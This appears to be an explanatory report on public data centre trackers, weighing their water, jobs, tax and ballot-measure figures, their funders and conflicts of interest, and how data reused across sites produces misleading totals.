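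The figure of 169 litres a second was probably the most Google would be allowed to pump, not its expected average use. Evaporating that much water would remove the heat of a data centre drawing about 400 MW, and $200 million would buy only a small fraction of that capacity. Campaigners who multiplied the pumping figure by the seconds in a year would have greatly overstated the site's consumption. The maximum was still relevant, because the permit would have allowed Google to pump that much.

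The authorities approved Google's data centre project in 2020. In February 2024, an environmental court partly reversed the permit and told Google to consider how climate change would affect the area's groundwater. That September, Google said it would restart the application with an air-cooled design.

Cerrillos is a better example of data affecting a project than Memphis or The Dalles, because the figure was public before approval and the redesign addressed the problem it had revealed. But the figure's effect can't be separated from the effects of the lawsuit and the drought, and Google might have changed the cooling for other reasons. The figure also came from a compulsory filing rather than an independent tracker's estimate.

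### Jobs, tax revenue and tax breaks

Supporters and opponents often quote local benefits that differ by a factor of a hundred, mostly because they count different things. In a 2025 study for the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, the consultancy PwC found that data centres supported 4.7 million American jobs in 2023. Only about 600,000 of these were in the industry itself, and the rest were at suppliers or at businesses where industry and supplier employees spent their wages. Many of those people would have had other jobs without data centres, so the total is not the number of jobs the industry created.

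Virginia's legislative research commission published a more cautious study in 2024. It estimated that data centres supported 74,000 jobs in the state each year, most of them from construction. A large building may need 1,500 construction workers at the busiest time, but construction lasts a year or two, and a typical building employs only about 50 people once it is running.

Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies to companies, reported in 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year through tax exemptions for data centres. An earlier study of 11 large deals by the group found an average subsidy of nearly $2 million per job.

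A simple example shows how a subsidy can get that large. Take a data centre with 100 MW of IT power and 100 permanent jobs, in a state that exempts its equipment from a 6% sales tax. At Epoch AI's estimated cost:

- Servers and networks: 0.1 GW × $26 billion = $2.6 billion
- Sales tax not collected: $2.6 billion × 0.06 = $156 million
- Subsidy per permanent job: $156 million ÷ 100 = **$1.56 million**

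The exemption can apply again whenever the company replaces its servers. But if the town charges a 1% annual property tax on the equipment, it will collect $26 million in the first year, then less as the equipment loses value. The state and the town can therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same project.

Subsidy per job is also a harsh measure for an industry whose main local benefit is tax revenue. A better question is whether the company would have come without the exemption. If so, the state lost $156 million, but if the company would have gone to a neighbouring state, there would have been no sales tax to collect. Public subsidy databases can show the value of a deal but not where the company would otherwise have built, and the company has a reason to exaggerate its other options.

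In April 2026, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, supported requiring public approval for any tax increment financing district worth more than $10 million, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). In such a district, a city uses expected growth in property tax to pay for roads, pipes or other work that a project needs. If that growth doesn't happen, the city may have to cover the cost.

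### Moratoria without a proposal

In 2026, many governments acted before a developer had applied. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres. It lasts a year, and the state has already issued guidelines for developers, according to reports collected by Data Center Watch. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a moratorium bill, LD 307. MultiState, which follows state legislation, reports that communities across the country then turned to ballot measures.

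Local governments gave various reasons for pausing:

- Santa Fe County, New Mexico, stopped new construction for 18 months while officials wrote land-use and environmental rules.
- Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota.
- Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached nearby communities. The town itself had received no proposal.

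Superior and Harpersville acted on information about projects in other places. A public map provides that kind of information, but there is no evidence that either council used one, and news of a $2 billion Google project spreads without a map. A map is more likely to make a difference for a small project, or for one that crosses a state border and gets little coverage on the other side.

Opposition can also start without a project. *Roseville has no data center proposal* (Micek, 2026) describes a dispute over a 240-acre field in Roseville, California, where nobody had proposed a data centre. A tracker based on applications would have had no entry for the site.

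### The November 2026 ballot measures

On 3 November, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reports that the side favouring limits won 40 of them:

| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| New zoning, or a requirement for voters' approval | 4 | Approved |
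| Financial guarantees from developers that seek tax breaks | 1 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement against data centres | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement in favour | 7 | Defeated |
| Change of permitted land use to allow data centres | 5 | Defeated |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Defeated |
| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Defeated |

Harwood was the only place where the side favouring limits lost. All three moratoria were in Maine, where the governor had stopped a statewide moratorium. Voters had also favoured limits in all six local measures earlier in the year. Voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban by 86% to 14% in June, stopping at least one project that was nearly ready for construction, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

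Nine of these 40 results were non-binding, and the rule on financial guarantees in Perry, Ohio, does not stop anyone from building. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) therefore overstates the outcome by saying that, in every measure except Harwood's, voters banned construction or halted every planned facility. More than half of the 41 measures were in Ohio, including four rezoning votes in Wilmington.

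Mahoney also reports that 77% of voters rejected data centre development. That figure does not represent the whole country. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so they were probably most common where opponents were already organised.

There is also more than one way to calculate such a percentage. The ballot tracker that Mahoney links to, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), sorts every result into "Restrict" or "Allow", so a "no" to a project counts as a vote to restrict. It gives both the pooled share of all votes and the median share across measures. Suppose 90% of 1,000 voters in a village and 60% of 50,000 in a city vote to restrict. The pooled share is 61%, but the median is 75%. The pooled share is better for describing voters, and the median is better for describing communities.

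### Did campaigners and officials use the trackers?

The new national maps came out too late to help put most of these measures on the ballot. More Than Just Parks released its tracker around 1 October. Its co-founder Pattiz (2026) wanted it to help people "have a say" in projects near their homes. The University of Virginia announced its tracker on 9 October. Measures normally have to qualify well before an election, so these two maps could have influenced only the last weeks of campaigning.

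Local concerns seem to have mattered more than national data. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres at almost every door. It is hard to trace a rise in household bills to a particular data centre, but voters could see the increase on their own bills without a tracker.

FracTracker's map is more closely connected to campaigns. According to Halt the Harm Network's *Stop Bad Data Centers (Issue #2)*, it combines permits, land records, responses to information requests and news reports, and links to petitions and local groups. A resident who finds a proposal on the map can therefore also find its opponents. This could help a campaign grow even if nobody cites the map's figures at a council meeting.

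Official records contain plenty of evidence, but much of it comes from the projects' own files. In June 2026, the environmental law group Earthjustice (2026) wrote to Palm Beach County, Florida, about a proposed AI data centre called Project Tango. It noted that the county had approved warehouses and a "server farm" in 2016, and argued that the new proposal was a very different kind of development. Officials could check that claim against their own files.

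California's Little Hoover Commission, an independent state oversight agency, likewise drew on a local dispute in a March 2026 report. It noted that people had challenged a developer's claims about renewable energy and recycled water at a proposed 330 MW data centre in Imperial County, and said it was unclear whether the promises would be legally binding (inewsource, 2026). Mapmakers can easily copy "100% renewable" from a press release, so the commission's caution is worth adopting.

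Images can attract attention without helping an official decide. In July 2026, while the developer of Project Jupiter in New Mexico was seeking air permits, campaigners published aerial photographs of the site with a report calling for a statewide moratorium (Food & Water Watch, *New Report, Photos Make Urgent Case for Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). The photographs show the size of the land, but the permits depended on how many tons of pollution the project would emit, which the state had calculated from the application. The photographs became part of an existing fight and added little evidence on the question the regulator had to decide.

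Counts of opposition have probably had more influence on developers. In 2025, the law firm Nixon Peabody wrote about "energy-first" strategies, but in May 2026 it advised clients that choosing a site now depended on "power-plus-permission" (Nixon Peabody, 2026). Its evidence included more than 300 state bills and more than 140 local groups. The second figure looks like the count in Data Center Watch's first report. That count had grown almost sixfold by the end of March 2026, so a developer relying on the older figure would have greatly underestimated the number of groups.

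Some ballot measures will create a new need for data. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. A data centre cooled entirely by evaporation would need to draw about 53 MW to use that much water, so most would exceed the electricity limit first. To apply the rule fairly, the city will have to decide whether 20 MW means IT power or total power. At a PUE of 1.2, a data centre with 18 MW of IT power would be under the limit if the city counts only IT power, but over it if the city counts total power.

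### Does information change people's minds?

A September 2025 poll found that 44% of Americans would welcome a data centre nearby, according to Fortune (2025). The poll measured support at one moment, so it doesn't show what would change that support. Comparing people who use a public map with people who don't wouldn't show whether the map changes opinions either, because people who already oppose a project have more reason to look it up.

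A survey experiment could provide better evidence by describing the same project to randomly chosen groups and giving each group different facts. For the hypothetical data centre in Banning, California, one group could learn that it would use less than 0.2% of the water attributed to large American data centres, and another that its use would equal about 5% of the city's consumption. A third could learn only the expected tax revenue. If support differed between the groups, the researchers could attribute the difference to the choice of figure. They would still need to test whether the effect lasted until a council meeting, after neighbours, developers and campaigners had added other figures.

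## Who runs and pays for the trackers, and how independent are they?

The figures that residents, developers and officials quote come from organisations with their own funders, customers and aims. Those interests suggest where to look for errors, though they don't make a figure wrong. Readers also need to know where a tracker got its data, since several maps may agree only because they copied the same database.

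| Tracker | Who runs it | Main income | What outsiders can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Non-profit research institute | Grants, plus paid research | All its data, if they credit the source |
| Energy and AI Observatory | IEA, an intergovernmental agency | Member governments | Online charts and maps |
| Global Energy Monitor | Non-profit | Foundations and individual donors | Free downloads |
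| Data Center Watch | 10a Labs, an AI security company | Its owner and report sales | Summaries and a newsletter; project data is for sale |
| Cleanview | Private company | Subscriptions | A basic tracker; the full platform is for subscribers |
| Piedmont Environmental Council | Conservation group | Donations | A free map of Virginia |

### Epoch AI's donor, clients and shares

Epoch AI says it exists to inform the public about AI and does not lobby or recommend policies. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists donations of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has provided $47.8 million since 2022, about 96% of the donations with a stated amount. It gave $2.74 million in March 2026 for the data centre tracker, and $22.7 million for general support in October.

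Epoch AI also does paid work for investors such as Bridgewater, and for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, whose computing capacity it tracks. It owns shares in chip and AI companies as part of a wider portfolio. The shares and its main donor, Coefficient Giving, could both give it an incentive to produce high estimates. Rapid growth is good for the shares, and Coefficient Giving also funds work on the risks of advanced AI, which seem more urgent if computing capacity is growing fast.

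There is little sign of this in the data. At Abilene, Epoch AI chose a figure near the bottom of its range, and it later cut its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site by nearly half. Outsiders can check the arithmetic in Epoch AI's spreadsheets. They would find it harder to repeat the image analysis that comes first, because the published method does not explain it in detail, as the Federation of American Scientists points out.

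Epoch AI has been slow to disclose a client before. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of mathematical ability in AI models, and then used it to show off a new model. AIChief's *AI benchmarking group faces criticism over OpenAI funding transparency* reports that Epoch AI was criticised for not revealing the funding sooner, and that some contributors reportedly did not know about it. The test was unrelated to data centres, but the episode shows why a list of clients is useful. Epoch AI's current list includes its work for OpenAI.

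### The IEA's industry partners

The IEA develops and maintains its observatory with "contributions of data and insights" from energy and technology companies. It has good reason to ask them for data. Technology Magazine's *AI and Energy* quotes the IEA as saying that there are no comprehensive global statistics on data centres' electricity use, so it has to model that use. But the companies decide what to share, and they would probably prefer low estimates of AI's electricity use and prominent examples of AI saving energy.

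The examples deserve more caution than the estimates. The IEA opened the observatory with 20 case studies of AI in the energy sector, gathered through a public call for "best practices" that gave companies with failed projects little reason to respond. In one, Hitachi Energy reports that its AI forecasts of California electricity prices were 87% accurate, compared with an industry expectation of 75%. The company has built those methods into a forecasting product. Google supplied two of the other case studies.

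Readers can compare the IEA's electricity estimates with Berkeley Lab's. The IEA has also published findings that developers may not welcome. Its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* uses satellite-based tracking to show that many gas projects at data centre sites are still at an early stage, as Cleanview also found.

### Trackers with a cause

Global Energy Monitor's *Funders* describes the organisation as "completely funded by philanthropy" and lists Bloomberg Philanthropies and the European Climate Foundation among its donors. In *Open data is a public good. GEM is committed to safeguarding it*, its executive director, Locke, says its nearly 100 staff track where there is a high risk of "fossil fuel lock-in", meaning new equipment that commits a country to burning fuel for decades. It has also worked with campaigners, including Coal Action Network Aotearoa, and helped build a collection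 of information on New Zealand coal for that group.

A large total for planned gas plants helps the case these donors and partners make. Construction had started on only a small part of the 189 GW that Global Energy Monitor counted for data centres. However, a reader who thinks the total is inflated can use each generating unit's status to exclude early proposals and add up the rest.

The Piedmont Environmental Council campaigns for tighter rules, so it has a similar interest in showing how many data centres are coming. It also lists sites at an early stage, which raises its count. A sceptical reader can check an entry against the county's planning file.

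### Trackers with something to sell

Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs and calls its research "objective, fact-based, and nonpartisan". According to Built In's *10a Labs*, the company's clients include "AI unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion) and some of the largest American corporations. The company therefore tracks local opposition to an industry it also works for. Its free newsletter covers the "political risks" to data centre projects, a term that reflects how a developer or investor would view protests.

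Data Center Watch priced its report on the second quarter of 2025 at $2,500. For the first quarter of 2026, it sells a ten-slide summary and a longer report, priced on request, with data on every project. Customers have more reason to buy if opposition looks serious and lasting. The free summary for that quarter called the increase "a structural shift rather than a cyclical spike", but the count of blocked and delayed projects fell by 40% in the next quarter. One fall doesn't disprove the claim, and nothing suggests that the researchers inflated their counts, but they were very confident about a trend they had measured for only a short time.

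The best way to check Data Center Watch is to examine its list of projects. The first report included that list for free, so readers could notice that one "blocked" project had returned to the same site. Outsiders have to buy the later reports to check them the same way.

Cleanview describes itself as "bootstrapped", meaning it has grown without outside investors. Its users include investors, analysts, sales teams and journalists. Founder Michael Thomas wrote in Cleanview's *A new way to track planned data centers* that he had "deep reservations" about AI but hoped the tracker would help customers power data centres with clean energy.

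Cleanview has a commercial reason to list many projects, because its subscribers want to hear about them early. Some of its leads come from developers' websites, and Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* acknowledges that companies may boast there about a 1 GW project in the hope of finding a tenant. The article also tells readers about other sources, such as a Texas permit database where Cleanview found 312 pages on OpenAI's Stargate project under the name "Longhorn Data Center". A resident could search the same records for free, but it took three people most of a summer to build the first version of Cleanview's dataset.

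### One dataset, very different totals

Epoch AI publishes its data under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone copy, adapt or sell it if they credit the source. As a result, many other maps and charts are based on it. GDELT Cloud, a data service, includes it in some paid plans, although anyone can download it for free from Epoch AI.

Reuse can introduce large errors, as happened with Epoch AI's older list of GPU clusters. The data centre company TRG Datacenters used 746 clusters from the list to rank countries. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* puts the United States at 39.7 million H100-equivalents. Digital Journal then reported on the ranking. A chart on Voronoi, which also credits Epoch AI, states that ten countries "collectively operate" clusters equal to 79 million H100s.

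That total is impossible, because Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that chip makers had delivered only about 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide. It most likely includes planned clusters. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the rules for the older list, allows these and marks them "Planned" in a status column, so anyone who adds up the whole file without using that column counts chips that nobody has made yet.

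TRG's power figures are another reason for caution. It gives the American clusters 19.8 GW, or about 2,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Colossus 2 has fewer than 1,200 per megawatt, even though its chips are much newer than those in most of the listed clusters. Either the H100-equivalent total includes future chips or the power figures are incomplete.

A page on Keenable, which an AI tool appears to have compiled, made the opposite mistake. It used only nine rows from the top of Epoch AI's file, all American, and showed 977,475 H100-equivalents in the United States and none elsewhere. A note on the page says that other countries are under-represented. Keenable and Voronoi both cite Epoch AI, but their totals differ by a factor of about 80.

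Other websites have been more careful. Globaia's *The Build-out*, an interactive chart of 86 sites, attributes every figure to Epoch AI and separates past figures from projections. It also replaces Epoch AI's commercial satellite photographs, which the open licence does not cover, with free European ones. But it describes all the past figures as "verified", although many are estimates with a wide margin of error.

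UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources* explains that the tracker computecompute.org starts with Epoch AI's data and adds permits from California, Virginia and Ireland, federal environmental records and county land records. Each record links to its source. A permit in the tracker that supports Epoch AI's figure is extra evidence, unless Epoch AI also used that permit. An entry with only Epoch AI's figure adds nothing to Epoch AI's data.

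### When agreement is not confirmation

The same problem affects national estimates. Berkeley Lab's model relies on commercial data from the research firms Omdia, S&P Global and IDC. Its estimate of electricity use fell when its data suppliers lowered their GPU counts. Any other model that used the old counts would also have been too high, and the two models would have appeared to confirm each other.

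The IEA's and Berkeley Lab's estimates for the United States in 2024 match closely, but this is strong evidence only if their equipment counts came from different sources.

Power plant trackers are linked in a similar way. Global Energy Monitor leads the ownership work for Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates emissions from individual sites (Mowat, Louis and Bird, 2026, *Climate TRACE Ownership Information*). If both name the same owner for a gas plant, that is probably one finding rather than two independent ones. Their ownership entries include citations and the date of the latest research, so a reader can check the original document.

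The sources of figures in news reports are easier to trace. Fortune (2026) and the Bloomberg column *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) both repeated Data Center Watch's totals for the first quarter of 2026, so they count as one source for those totals.

### Which countries get attention?

Cleanview and Data Center Watch cover only the United States. Epoch AI covers the world, but 36 of its 96 sites are in five American states, including 14 in Texas, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. The United States has most of the world's AI computing capacity, but many of its local governments also put permits online, which may make its sites easier to find. Only three of the 86 sites in Globaia's chart are Chinese, which Globaia attributes to the limits of open sources.

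Chinese entries can also be harder to check. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* removes the names and links of Chinese clusters to protect its sources, and rounds their values to one significant figure. A cluster with 14,000 chips would appear as 10,000. Epoch AI believes the list is "broadly representative", though it covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity in March 2025. A ranking of countries based on such a list partly reflects how much each country discloses.

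The search method may have added to the imbalance. Epoch AI ran Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to extract cluster names from the articles. Staff looked up each name by hand, which should catch false names from GPT-4o but can't find clusters that the searches missed. English search terms probably miss more clusters in countries where the press uses another language.

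Epoch AI uses AI tools, for example to search permit databases, and says that its team checks every data point. Industrial Info Resources, a commercial competitor, advertises "no AI-generated data" in its *IIR Data Center Construction Intelligence* and relies on phone calls to project supervisors and engineers. These sources may know things that no permit contains, but they work for the projects they describe, and customers cannot check a phone call as easily as a public document.

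### What happens when funding ends?

None of the six trackers in the table has closed, but grants usually have an end date. Ford Foundation's *General support to develop and share information* records a $300,000 grant to Global Energy Monitor that ran from April 2021 to March 2023. Global Energy Monitor has many donors and could probably survive losing one, but Epoch AI would find it much harder to replace Coefficient Giving.

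If an openly licensed tracker closes, others can republish its data as long as a copy exists. But someone would still have to pay for new satellite images and for staff to read permits, or the database would soon go out of date. Others would normally need a commercial tracker's permission to republish its paid records, and those records could disappear if the company closed.

An abandoned database can also keep misleading people. Epoch AI has replaced its list of GPU clusters with a newer database of data centres and labelled the old list "deprecated", but charts based on the old list don't carry that label. A tracker that ran out of money might not have staff to add a warning at all.

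### Six questions to ask of any tracker

A reader can test a tracker in a few minutes by choosing one site they know and looking for answers to these questions:

1. What counts as a project, and does "capacity" mean IT power or total power? Does the total include planned sites?
2. Does each entry link to a source? If the link leads to another tracker, what was that tracker's source?
3. When did someone last check this entry? The date on the page may only show when the publisher last changed the website.
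4. How large could the error be, and has anyone compared the estimates with real figures?
5. Is there a public record of corrections? Epoch AI's log, for example, shows old and new values. If a large tracker has never recorded a correction, its staff may not be looking for mistakes.
6. Who funds the tracker, who buys from it, and would they prefer a higher or a lower number?
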